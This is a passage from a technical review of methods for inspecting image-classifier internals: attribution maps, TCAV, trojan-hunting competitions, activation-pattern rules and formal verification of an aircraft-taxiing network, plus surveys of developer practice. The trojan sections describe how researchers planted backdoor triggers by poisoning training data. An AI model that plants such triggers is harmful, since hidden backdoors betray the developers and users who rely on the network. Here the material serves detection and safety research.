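All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not. The gradient map's similarity to the ideal was 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the normal one. For dog breeds, the normal network scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the faulty one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag but also gave the most false alarms, as expected of a method that resembles an edge detector. None of the methods could show the reliance on blur.

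The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the two networks' maps of clean images did differ. But two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, and the measure doesn't include that comparison. An inspector also has only one network, and nothing in its maps of clean images indicates a tag that those images don't contain.

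### Testing for a concept by name

The team also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. An attribution map shows where the evidence is, whereas TCAV tests whether a class depends on a concept that the inspector chooses. It has four steps:

1. Collect images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, and others that do not.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights form the concept vector $v_C$, which points in the direction in which activations change when the concept is present.
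3. For each image $x$ of the class, compute how the class score $h_k$ changes when the layer's activations $f_l(x)$ move slightly in that direction:

$$S_C(x)=\nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

4. Report the share of the class's images for which $S_C$ is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units and the concept vector $v_C$ is (0.6, 0.8). An image whose class-score gradient is (2, −1) gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the concept raises its class score. An image with the gradient (−1, 0.5) gives −0.2. If three of four images give positive values, the TCAV score is 0.75. The linear classifier produces a vector for any set of images, so Adebayo and colleagues trained it 100 times and tested whether the result was statistically significant.

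For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors use to judge bone age, including the wrist and the finger joints. When the team tested for the tag and the stripes as concepts, TCAV revealed that the faulty networks relied on them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. It did not reveal the blur. When the team tested only the six anatomical concepts, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly, so an inspector who didn't think to test for a tag would have had no warning.

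A third kind of method ranks the training images by how much each one influences the network's error on a given test image. If the test image has a tag, tagged training images rank highest. Here too, the inspector has to choose a tagged test image first. Another method, ACE, cuts images into segments and proposes concepts automatically, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

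### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Participants saw the network's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told one group about possible shortcuts and did not tell the other. The table gives the median ratings:

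| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had TCAV and knew about the possible shortcuts rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. Even this result is modest, since the same group gave the normal network a 3.

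Among people who had received no warning, those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the faulty network one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But the faulty network's lower rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop a release. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both networks equally, which suggests that the images made people more cautious without helping them tell the networks apart. Medians on a five-point scale are also a crude measure. People who had received a warning and saw only predictions rated the faulty network higher than the normal one.

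The team concludes that these methods can confirm a visible shortcut that an inspector already suspects. In the studies of the COVID-19 networks and the AlexNet grass map, someone either already suspected a shortcut or happened to look at the right image. The engineer with the knee X-rays has no suspicion to check and has not happened on such an image.

### A classifier that reads the explanations

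Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more evidence of shortcuts than people can see. They also criticised the three measures, showing that "explanations" made of pure noise still got a known-signal score of 0.965, compared with 1.0 for ideal heat maps. The scores also use different units for different kinds of explanation, so they cannot show whether a heat map or a list of training images is better.

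Their alternative replaces the human inspector with a trained classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They generated explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained the classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the score, and 50% means it found no useful information. For a perfect classifier, the average error in bits would be

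$$\ell=1-D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of network produce indistinguishable explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The team used accuracy instead because their classifiers were rarely good enough for this equation to hold.

The experiments used simple pictures of flat and three-dimensional shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the shortcut. The table gives the results for heat maps made with integrated gradients. "Unrelated images" do not contain the shortcut and belong to classes it was never linked to.

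| Shortcut | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

For 3D shapes, the classifier almost always identified a faulty network from a single heat map of an unrelated image, although a person would see nothing suspicious in it. Learning a shortcut for one class had apparently changed how the network processed the other classes.

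This does not contradict the study with 200 people, because the classifier learned from 70 networks with exactly the same shortcut, an advantage that no inspector has. The engineer with the knee X-rays would have to guess the shortcut, train dozens of networks with and without it, and check the suspect network. Once the engineer had guessed the shortcut, pasting a tag onto some X-rays would be easier. The experiment also doesn't show whether a classifier trained on stripes would detect a network that relies on a tag, which would be closer to finding an unknown fault.

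### Twelve trojans in one network

Images with the shortcut are sometimes unavailable. Feature synthesis does not need them, since it builds an input from scratch. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether such methods can help people find trojans. They planted 12 in a ResNet-50, each of which produced a randomly chosen wrong class:

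| Kind of trojan | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object that naturally occurs in the image | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31–43% |

To plant the patch and style trojans, the researchers altered and relabelled 1 in every 3,000 training images. For the natural-object trojans, they changed only labels, on about 1 image in 1,500, which taught the network, for instance, that a picture containing a fork shows a cicada. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class. The green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but did not have this effect on other objects. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 points.

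The team first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy task. They pasted the patch triggers into 100 images and measured how well each method highlighted the patch for the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. Many did no better than an edge detector. Only occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus had used to check their projections, consistently did better. The task suits occlusion because covering a patch that causes the wrong answer removes its effect. Occlusion would work less well on features that are very small, very large or spread over several places.

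They then tested nine synthesis methods, seven existing and two new. Each method had to produce ten pictures of a trigger without access to any image that contained it. The team recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups, one for each method and one that saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

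The best method led people to the right answer 49% of the time. With 100 people per group, the standard error for any one trojan is up to 5 points. Showing the pictures from all nine methods gave the best results, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Three other results bear on how inspectors should work:

- Synthesising images for the output unit of the wrong class worked better than doing so for the ten internal units that most affected it. The team suggests that several units together usually represent a trigger, and that many of the chosen units had little to do with it.
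- The way of building the image mattered. Expressing it as a sum of waves, as *Feature Visualization* had done, gave no convincing successes, while producing it with a small pattern-generating network was among the better methods.
- No method helped people find the style trojans.

The most successful methods came from research on attacks. Robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator to make a patch, paste it into many pictures, and adjust the generator's internal activations until the network gives the chosen wrong answer. The generator keeps the patch looking like an object, so people can describe it. SNAFUE, one of the new methods, searches for real images that have the same effect. It compares the network's activations for the synthetic patches with those for 265,457 natural patches, takes the 300 most similar, and keeps the ten that fool the network best. It can miss a planted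 trigger even if the trigger is in the collection. When the team added the four patch triggers, SNAFUE put only two of them in its top ten.

### Four secret triggers

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe a contest on the same network. One challenge was to beat the 49% record on the 12 known trojans. The other was to identify four secret triggers, all natural objects, by any means. Only the triggers were secret, so entrants knew which class each trojan produced: lawn mower, drum, coho salmon or punching bag. The triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of images. The table gives the five entries' guesses:

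| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

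RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four. RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, also set the new record on the 12 known trojans. It trains an image generator to make patches that cause the network to output the wrong class but don't look like that class. It then compares the classes the trojaned network confuses to the classes a clean network confuses.

TextCAVs, by Nicolson, adapts TCAV so that the inspector does not need to collect images of a concept. A linear layer translates CLIP's vector for a word into the activation space of the network under inspection, so any word can serve as a concept. Nicolson had a language model list words related to each ImageNet class, measured how sensitive the wrong class was to each word, and subtracted the sensitivity of a clean network. In an invented example, "drum" has a sensitivity of 0.9 to "drumstick" and 0.5 to "carrot" in the trojaned network, and 0.9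 and 0.1 in the clean one. The differences are 0 and 0.4, so "carrot" ranks first. Without the subtraction, a class's ordinary features would hide the trojan.

Two of the other three entries had this problem too. Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation synthesises images for the output unit with very few constraints, and they noted that a class's ordinary features tended to crowd out the trigger. FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, penalises resemblance to the class, uses CLIP to describe the resulting pattern in words, and then uses an image generator to turn the pattern and description into a realistic picture.

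Some of the guesses scored as wrong may be true of the network, since the planted fault may not be the only right answer. Boxing gloves probably appear in many training photographs of punching bags, so the network could well use them as evidence of a punching bag. Guessing boxing gloves counts as a mistake in the contest because the experimenters planted a potted plant, but a developer might want to know about both.

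### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Training usually links a trojan's trigger very strongly to the wrong answer it causes. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that finding trojans may be much easier than ordinary debugging. Participants also knew that a fault existed and had to choose the correct answer from eight options. A developer who checks a network before release doesn't know whether there is a fault or which of 1,000 classes it affects.

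Having a clean network for comparison is an even larger advantage. Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the trojaned network with one that had no trojan. A network that learns a shortcut from its training data usually has no clean counterpart, because another network trained on the same data would probably learn the same shortcut.

Natural shortcuts are easier to find than planted trojans in that they come from the training data, so the developer already has images that contain them. Sorting or inspecting those images may be enough to find the shortcuts, whereas a trojan planted by an outsider may have a trigger that appears in none of the developer's images. But natural shortcuts are harder to judge. A network that labels any image containing a fork as a cicada clearly has a fault, while snow in the background may be reasonable evidence that an image shows a fox.

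SNAFUE has also found faults that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-18 without trojans, looking for patches that would make the network mistake each ImageNet class for one of the five classes it most often confused with that class. Pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. About 7% of the natural patches fooled the network on at least half of the images, compared with about 10% of patches cut from pictures of the wrong class itself. The team also reproduced all nine pasting attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of, including three from the work on activation atlases, without a person guiding the search. The method was much less successful with unrelated classes. When the team tried to make the network label clothing as traffic objects, to see how a car might fail to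 detect a pedestrian, only 1 of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images.

A person still has to work out what the patches have in common. One set, meant to change the network's classification from one dog breed to another, showed brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it was unclear which of these mattered. A developer would have to test each one separately.

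Newer benchmarks mostly test whether a tool catches a deliberate attack. They do not measure how often people notice a shortcut that a CNN has picked up by itself. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists the main contests. The largest is TrojAI, a series of 27 tasks that ran from 2020 to 2024 and covered 18 types of model, from image classifiers to language models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, appeared in 2026. TrojAI's entrants had to detect or remove trojans, which a program can do without helping anyone understand the trigger. Entrants in a 2025 contest did have to identify hidden triggers, but in models that forecast time series.

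## Checking an aircraft-taxiing network against safety requirements

A developer who knows of no specific fault to look for, such as a trojan, can start from a requirement and compare what happens inside the network on images where it meets the requirement with what happens on images where it does not. Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) did this in *Case Study* with a CNN that helps an aircraft follow the painted centre line of a taxiway.

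Boeing developed the network as a research prototype. It takes a 360×200 colour picture from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the cross-track error (the distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (the angle to the line in degrees). A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, and the camera then takes the next picture. The network has five convolutional layers, then fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 units, and two outputs.

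The team's correctness requirement is that the estimates lie within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the true values. Its safety requirement limits the estimates themselves to 10 metres and 90 degrees. This network can't break the safety requirement, because its code keeps the outputs inside those limits. The aircraft could still run off the taxiway, since an estimate of 2 metres is within the limits even if the true distance is 12. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes the same point about the network's outputs.

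### Turning activations into rules

The team used a method called Prophecy, which Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. It assumes that much of a network's logic lies in which units are on and which are off. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the current version, which has five steps:

1. Run the network on many images and record whether each unit in a late layer is on (its output is above zero) or off.
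2. Label each image according to whether the network's output met the requirement.
3. Train a decision tree, which asks about one unit at a time, to predict the label.
4. Keep every path through the tree that ends in images with only one label. The conditions along the path form an activation pattern.
5. Test each pattern on new images, or try to prove it.

Suppose the tree asks about unit 1 first. If unit 1 is off in 40 images and the network's estimate is good in all of them, "unit 1 off" becomes a rule with a support of 40. If the images with unit 1 on have mixed labels, the tree asks about another unit. In general, a rule states that whenever the activations $F_l(x)$ of layer $l$ match the pattern $\sigma$, the output $F(x)$ has the property $P$:

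$$\sigma(F_l(x))\Rightarrow P(F(x))$$

From 13,885 images, Kadron and colleagues obtained 396 patterns for correct estimates and 418 for incorrect ones, each with a support of at least 10 images. Under one pattern, the cross-track estimate is within 1 metre of the truth if units 33, 53, 64, 67 and 71 of the first fully connected layer are all off. This pattern had a support of 1,792 images, or 13% of the total. A pattern for incorrect estimates requires units 20 and 53 to be on and five others to be off. Unit 53 has opposite states in the two patterns, so it would be a good unit to inspect first.

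A pattern's support comes from the same images that produced it, so it is weak evidence of how the pattern will perform on new ones. On 2,777 separate images, the best patterns for incorrect estimates had a precision above 70%, so up to three in ten of their warnings could be false. The patterns for correct estimates had higher precision.

A precise rule can still cover few cases. Gopinath and colleagues give two rules for a network that reads handwritten digits, and neither had exceptions on the training images. On new images, the rule for "5" was always right and covered 78% of the fives that the network recognised. The rule for "2" was right 95% of the time but covered only 18% of the twos.

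### Picturing what a pattern depends on

Attribution maps usually show how much each part of an image contributed to a class score, but a network that estimates a distance has no classes. When Kadron and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, to the cross-track output, it highlighted most of the picture. They then computed the map for the units in a pattern instead of for the output. For the pattern with five units off, the map highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, which domain experts expected the network to use.

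The team also averaged the maps of consecutive images that matched the same pattern to find what the images had in common. For correct estimates, the longest runs were 236 images for cross-track error and 795 for heading error. Averaging over a long run did not always help. In the run of 236 images, the average map highlighted only a tiny area, probably because the relevant feature moved across the picture as the aircraft moved.

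For the pattern that predicts incorrect estimates, the maps suggested two causes. In one scene they highlighted a blue line, which the team thought was probably interfering with the estimate. In another they highlighted nothing, which suggests the network found no feature to measure from. Painting over the blue line and running the network again would test the first explanation, but the paper reports no such test.

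### Using patterns as warnings

A pattern that predicts errors can also serve as a run-time monitor, a check that runs while the network is in use. This takes little extra computation because the network computes the activations anyway. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tried this on 11,108 images in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. An image failed the check if it matched a pattern for an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and 9,125 images (82%) passed.

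The team sorted the estimates into classes because their model of the controller uses a few discrete positions and headings. The heading class was correct for 70.0% of all images and 76.0% of those that passed. The cross-track position class was correct for 62.4% and 65.8%, respectively.

The check rejected 1,983 images. The network had the heading class wrong in 1,143 of them, so the check caught about a third of the 3,333 wrong headings. It also rejected 840 images with the correct heading class, although it may have rejected some of those because of their position estimates.

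Păsăreanu and colleagues then estimated how the network's errors would affect the aircraft. They turned the error rates into probabilities; when the aircraft was heading straight, for example, the network's output was correct 67.5% of the time. They combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement, and used a program to compute the chance that the aircraft would move more than 8 metres from the line and the chance that it would turn more than 35 degrees from it. Both chances were lower with the check than without it.

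In this model, the camera takes another picture after a failed check, and the system stops after a set number of failures in a row. Each new picture is assumed to be independent of the last. With a failure rate of 17.9%, three failures in a row have a probability of $0.179^3$, or about 0.6%. But Kadron and colleagues had found runs of up to 34 consecutive images that matched one pattern for cross-track errors, and up to 65 for heading errors. A picture taken a moment later may therefore fail for the same reason, so the system would probably stop more often than the model predicts. The calculation also assumes that images taken during operation resemble those in the test set.

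Warnings may work less well in larger networks. Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules in CLIP's image network, using 400 images of cars and trucks that CLIP classified correctly and 97 that it misclassified. On new images, a rule for detecting errors was right only 36% of the time and found 8% of the errors.

### Proving a bound over a region

A network with one input $x$ and two ReLU units shows how a verifier, a program that looks for formal proofs, works:

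$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

The requirement is that $y$ stays at or below 1.5 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two upper limits shows only that $y$ is at most 2. This bound is too loose because the two units can't both reach 1 for the same input.

The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the region at 0. When $x$ is positive, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1. When $x$ is negative, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is also at most 1. Both halves meet the requirement, which completes the proof. This technique, called branch and bound, becomes slow in networks with many units. An activation pattern reduces the work by fixing some units in advance. For example, if the pattern fixes $h_2$ as off, the verifier has only one half to check.

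Kadron and colleagues could not prove anything about Boeing's network because their solver, Marabou, could not handle the network's convolutions and ELU units (ELU is a smooth variant of ReLU). They instead used TinyNet, a much smaller network for the same task, which shrinks each picture to 16×8 grey values and has about 2,300 parameters.

For each run of consecutive images that matched a pattern, the team took the lowest and highest value of every pixel. These values define a box that contains all the images in the run and many others. The team then used Marabou to try to prove that the cross-track estimate stays within 10 metres for every image in the box that matches the pattern. They proved this for 33 of 111 runs of at least five images, and the longest of these had 17 images. With tighter limits of 8 or 5 metres, the longest had 9.

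Some of these proofs succeeded even without the pattern as a condition, but using the pattern to select the images had still helped. When the team drew boxes around random sequences whose outputs also met the requirement, they could not prove the requirement for any of these boxes.

The proofs show that TinyNet's estimate stays within a limit, but not that it is correct. Correctness is harder to prove because the solver would need the aircraft's true position for every image in the box, and the developers know it only for the labelled images.

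If a proof fails, the solver may return a counterexample. Marabou found a counterexample in 19 of 58 runs for the 10-metre limit. The team converted these back into full-size images so that developers could judge whether a camera might see such a scene, and 17 of the images still matched the pattern. The check matters because every pixel in the box can vary separately, which allows many images that would never occur on a taxiway.

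A rule that the current version of Prophecy reports as "proved" may cover only one image. When Prophecy cannot prove a rule over the full region, it first fixes the layer's activations to those of one example and then fixes the input to a single image. This last step always succeeds. Prophecy proved the rule for the digit "5" over the full region in 15 seconds, but for "2" it ruled out only six of the nine other digits over that region before time ran out.

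### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since the work on TinyNet. An annual competition compares them on the same problems, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The problems varied widely in the size of the network and the kind of requirement:

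| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Suitable advice over given ranges of five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | The steering output stays close to a simple linear formula |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays stable when some sensor readings change by 5–40%, or moves in the right direction |
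| Recognising objects in a room | 466,000–7.4 million | The same label when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre |
| Classifying photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million | The same label when between one and all of the 150,528 pixel values change |

Three verifiers solved all 186 collision-avoidance problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days. Image classifiers remain harder to verify. One seven-layer CNN, trained to be easy to verify, classified 83.5% of small CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the photographs would keep the correct label if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255, less than 1% of the full range. It solved 38 of 60 problems about such networks, in a set chosen to include difficult ones.

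In the taxiing problem, attaching an image generator to the controller avoids the need for requirements on individual pixels. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen input ranges, but not real images it can't produce, such as one with an unfamiliar marking.

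A verifier can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Wehbe and Bak created Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### Stating a requirement in concepts

None of these requirements resembles one that a dermatologist might want for a melanoma detector, which is that the diagnosis should depend on the lesion and not on a ruler in the photograph. A verifier needs limits on pixel values, and no simple set of limits describes every ruler at every angle and in every light. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, identifies this as a main obstacle to verifying networks that work from camera images. A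 developer could mark the ruler in one photograph and require that no change to those pixels alters the diagnosis, but that would cover only one photograph. The dermatologist's requirement is also difficult because it concerns the reason for an answer, while most requirements limit only the answer.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write requirements about concepts instead of pixels. They use CLIP to represent the concepts, as SemanticLens does to label units. For example, if a network answers "truck", the image should show wheels more strongly than ears:

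$$\text{predict}(\text{truck})\Rightarrow \text{wheels}>\text{ears}$$

To check this for a ResNet-18, the team averaged CLIP's vectors for several captions about wheels to get a direction for that concept, and did the same for ears. They also learned a linear map from the ResNet's last features to CLIP's image vectors. A solver then looked for features that the network would classify as a truck but that lie closer to the "ears" direction than to the "wheels" direction. The solver had to examine only the final layer, which is linear, so each check took at most a few seconds.

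Suppose the mapped features have two components, one for wheels and one for ears. If the wheels component ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and the ears component from 0.1 to 0.4, the wheels component always exceeds the ears component by at least 0.1, so the requirement holds. If the wheels component can fall to 0.3, the solver finds a point where the ears component is larger by 0.1 and returns 0.1 as the size of the violation.

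Mangal and colleagues derived 522 comparisons of this kind for ten classes and found that the requirements held only in small regions. They used Prophecy's patterns to divide the truck images into 11 boxes, which reduced the violations. But only two boxes met every requirement, and each contained just one valid input. They also found that many violations came from unrealistic points in the boxes and were not real faults in the network.

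Even a successful proof would depend on how well CLIP represents the concepts, and it would not show which concepts affect the network's output. A melanoma detector could meet the requirement "irregular border > ruler" on a photograph and still rely on the ruler. It could also violate the requirement on a photograph with a large ruler that it correctly ignores. Adding or removing the ruler and running the network again, as Dreyer and colleagues did with pasted rulers, tests the ruler's influence more directly.

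### Counting active units

Inspectors can also use a network's activity to judge whether a set of tests is thorough enough. Testers of ordinary software often measure the share of the code that their tests run. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a similar measure for neural networks. It is the share of units $U$ whose activation $a_u$ exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one image in the test set $T$:

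$$\mathrm{coverage}=\frac{\big|\{u\in U:\ a_u(x)>t\text{ for some }x\in T\}\big|}{|U|}$$

DeepXplore searches for images that make several networks for the same task disagree, while activating units that earlier tests left inactive. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and identified the question of when testing is complete as one of five main themes.

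High coverage is easy to reach without testing much. In the two-unit network above, the inputs 0.5 and −0.5 activate both units, giving 100% coverage at a threshold of 0. Those two tests would miss a fault that appears only near 1. Coverage also doesn't measure combinations of units. The taxiing network's pattern for incorrect estimates involves seven units, and a test set could put each of them into the required state without ever producing all seven states at once.

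In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) raised coverage by modifying existing attacks to produce more varied activations, then compared the resulting test images. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected faults, less natural images and a stronger bias towards certain classes. Measuring coverage may still help testers find units that no test has activated, but raising it is a poor goal in itself. Prophecy's developers have proposed measuring coverage with their rules instead, which take combinations of units into account.

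### Pictures in a safety argument

Zhang and Li explain that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires a safety case, an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that the evidence shows the product meets them.

For the taxiing network, one requirement might be that markings other than the centre line do not affect the estimate. The map that highlights the blue line is a reason to doubt this, and it gives testers a specific image to alter. Maps that highlight the centre line would support the requirement, but only for the images shown and only if the maps are faithful to the network. Even many such maps could not show that the estimate is within 1 metre of the truth, because checking that requires labelled test images. They also could not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, because that depends on the controller and the aircraft's movement as well.

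The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. According to the 2024 guidance, engineers and investigators need explanations to understand a system during development or after an incident, while pilots and other users need clear and timely explanations during operation. Pictures of activation patterns suit engineers better, while pilots are better served by a run-time warning. The agency also asks for evidence about the training data, the training process and the trained network's performance and robustness, so an explanation alone would not be enough.

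Aviation developers also have to show that a system has no unintended functions. Collins Aerospace, which supplied the competition's networks for estimating the life of aircraft parts, calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing this. But a verifier can only check written requirements, and developers are unlikely to write one about blue lines until an inspection gives them a reason to.

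## Why deployed systems often go without internal inspection

Public records rarely show whether the developers of a deployed CNN inspected its internals. Teams may carry out checks that they never publish, so the belief that developers skip inspection is based partly on a lack of published reports. Interviews, surveys and the public documents of approved medical devices give some evidence of what developers do.

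### What developers and public documents report

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation methods. They hoped such methods would help them find out why a model failed on certain inputs, notice changes in the data after release, and pass internal audits. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations. Engineers were the main users, mostly to check a model before release. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by a model's decisions.

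Limited inspection was therefore common in this group, but most of the organisations using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a body that promotes good practice, and were probably more interested in them than most. Their methods explained one prediction at a time. Nobody reported deploying a method that describes a whole model, though some had studied such methods in research. One obstacle to wider use was that explanations often conflicted with experts' understanding, so an expert had to review them first. Some explanations also took too long to compute or risked exposing private data, and many organisations had not decided what they wanted an explanation for.

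*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners have increasingly adopted interpretability toolkits since 2023 and now adapt the popular methods SHAP and LIME to their own needs. Both methods can work by changing a network's input and observing its output, so their wider use does not mean that more developers examine the filters or units inside the network.

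In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, so the survey can't show how many developers go without them. About 53% of respondents had wanted to debug a model, and only 9% mentioned complying with regulations.

Documents for approved medical devices cover more products but in less detail. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 public summaries of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2021 and 2025. They reviewed 519 in detail, and 18 of these (3.5%) disclosed an explanation method, most often a generic visualisation, a heat map or a highlighted region. They had excluded the other 586 for lack of relevant evidence, so the share of all summaries may be closer to 1.6%. By comparison, 299 summaries reported evidence of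 robustness. Salih and colleagues point out that a missing item may mean the manufacturer either did not do the work or did not report it. A heat map that a product displays to doctors also does not prove that anyone inspected the network before release.

Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the package inserts of 20 AI radiology products approved in Japan. For tests of the software alone, 16 inserts gave the number of cases but not the patients' age, sex or background. The review shows that hospitals learn little from the inserts beyond accuracy figures, though it did not look for explanation methods. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products for transparency. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, and only seven products had a summary of their method.

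### COVID-19 networks that failed at other hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many CNNs that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The positive training images often came from one source and the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks and audited them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

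The researchers' first training set combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. The second came from one region of Spain and had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images. The researchers trained networks on each set and tested them on both sources. For one training set, AUC fell from 0.995 on images from the same source to 0.70 on images from the other source. For the other training set, it fell from 0.992 to 0.76. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

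An ordinary test set would have hidden this failure completely. The team then used several tools to find the cause:

| Tool | What it showed | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Test on images from other hospitals | A large drop in AUC | Labelled images from a new source |
| Attribution maps | Credit for side markers, image corners, the diaphragm and the heart's outline, as well as the lungs | The network's gradients |
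| Generated images | Differences between positive and negative images in the lungs, the markers and the image borders | About a week of computing per generator |
| Edited images | A change in the network's answer when a marker or the shoulders moved | A specific suspicion |
| Extra networks trained to predict other properties | Sex and the direction of the X-ray beam were still predictable at new hospitals | Labels for those properties |

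The image generators learned to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. They trained without the classifiers, so their changes alone showed only what a classifier could use. When DeGrave's team ran the classifiers on the altered images, the answers reliably changed, which suggests that the generators had altered most of what the classifiers relied on. Some of the changes were in the lungs, so the classifiers may also have learned real signs of disease.

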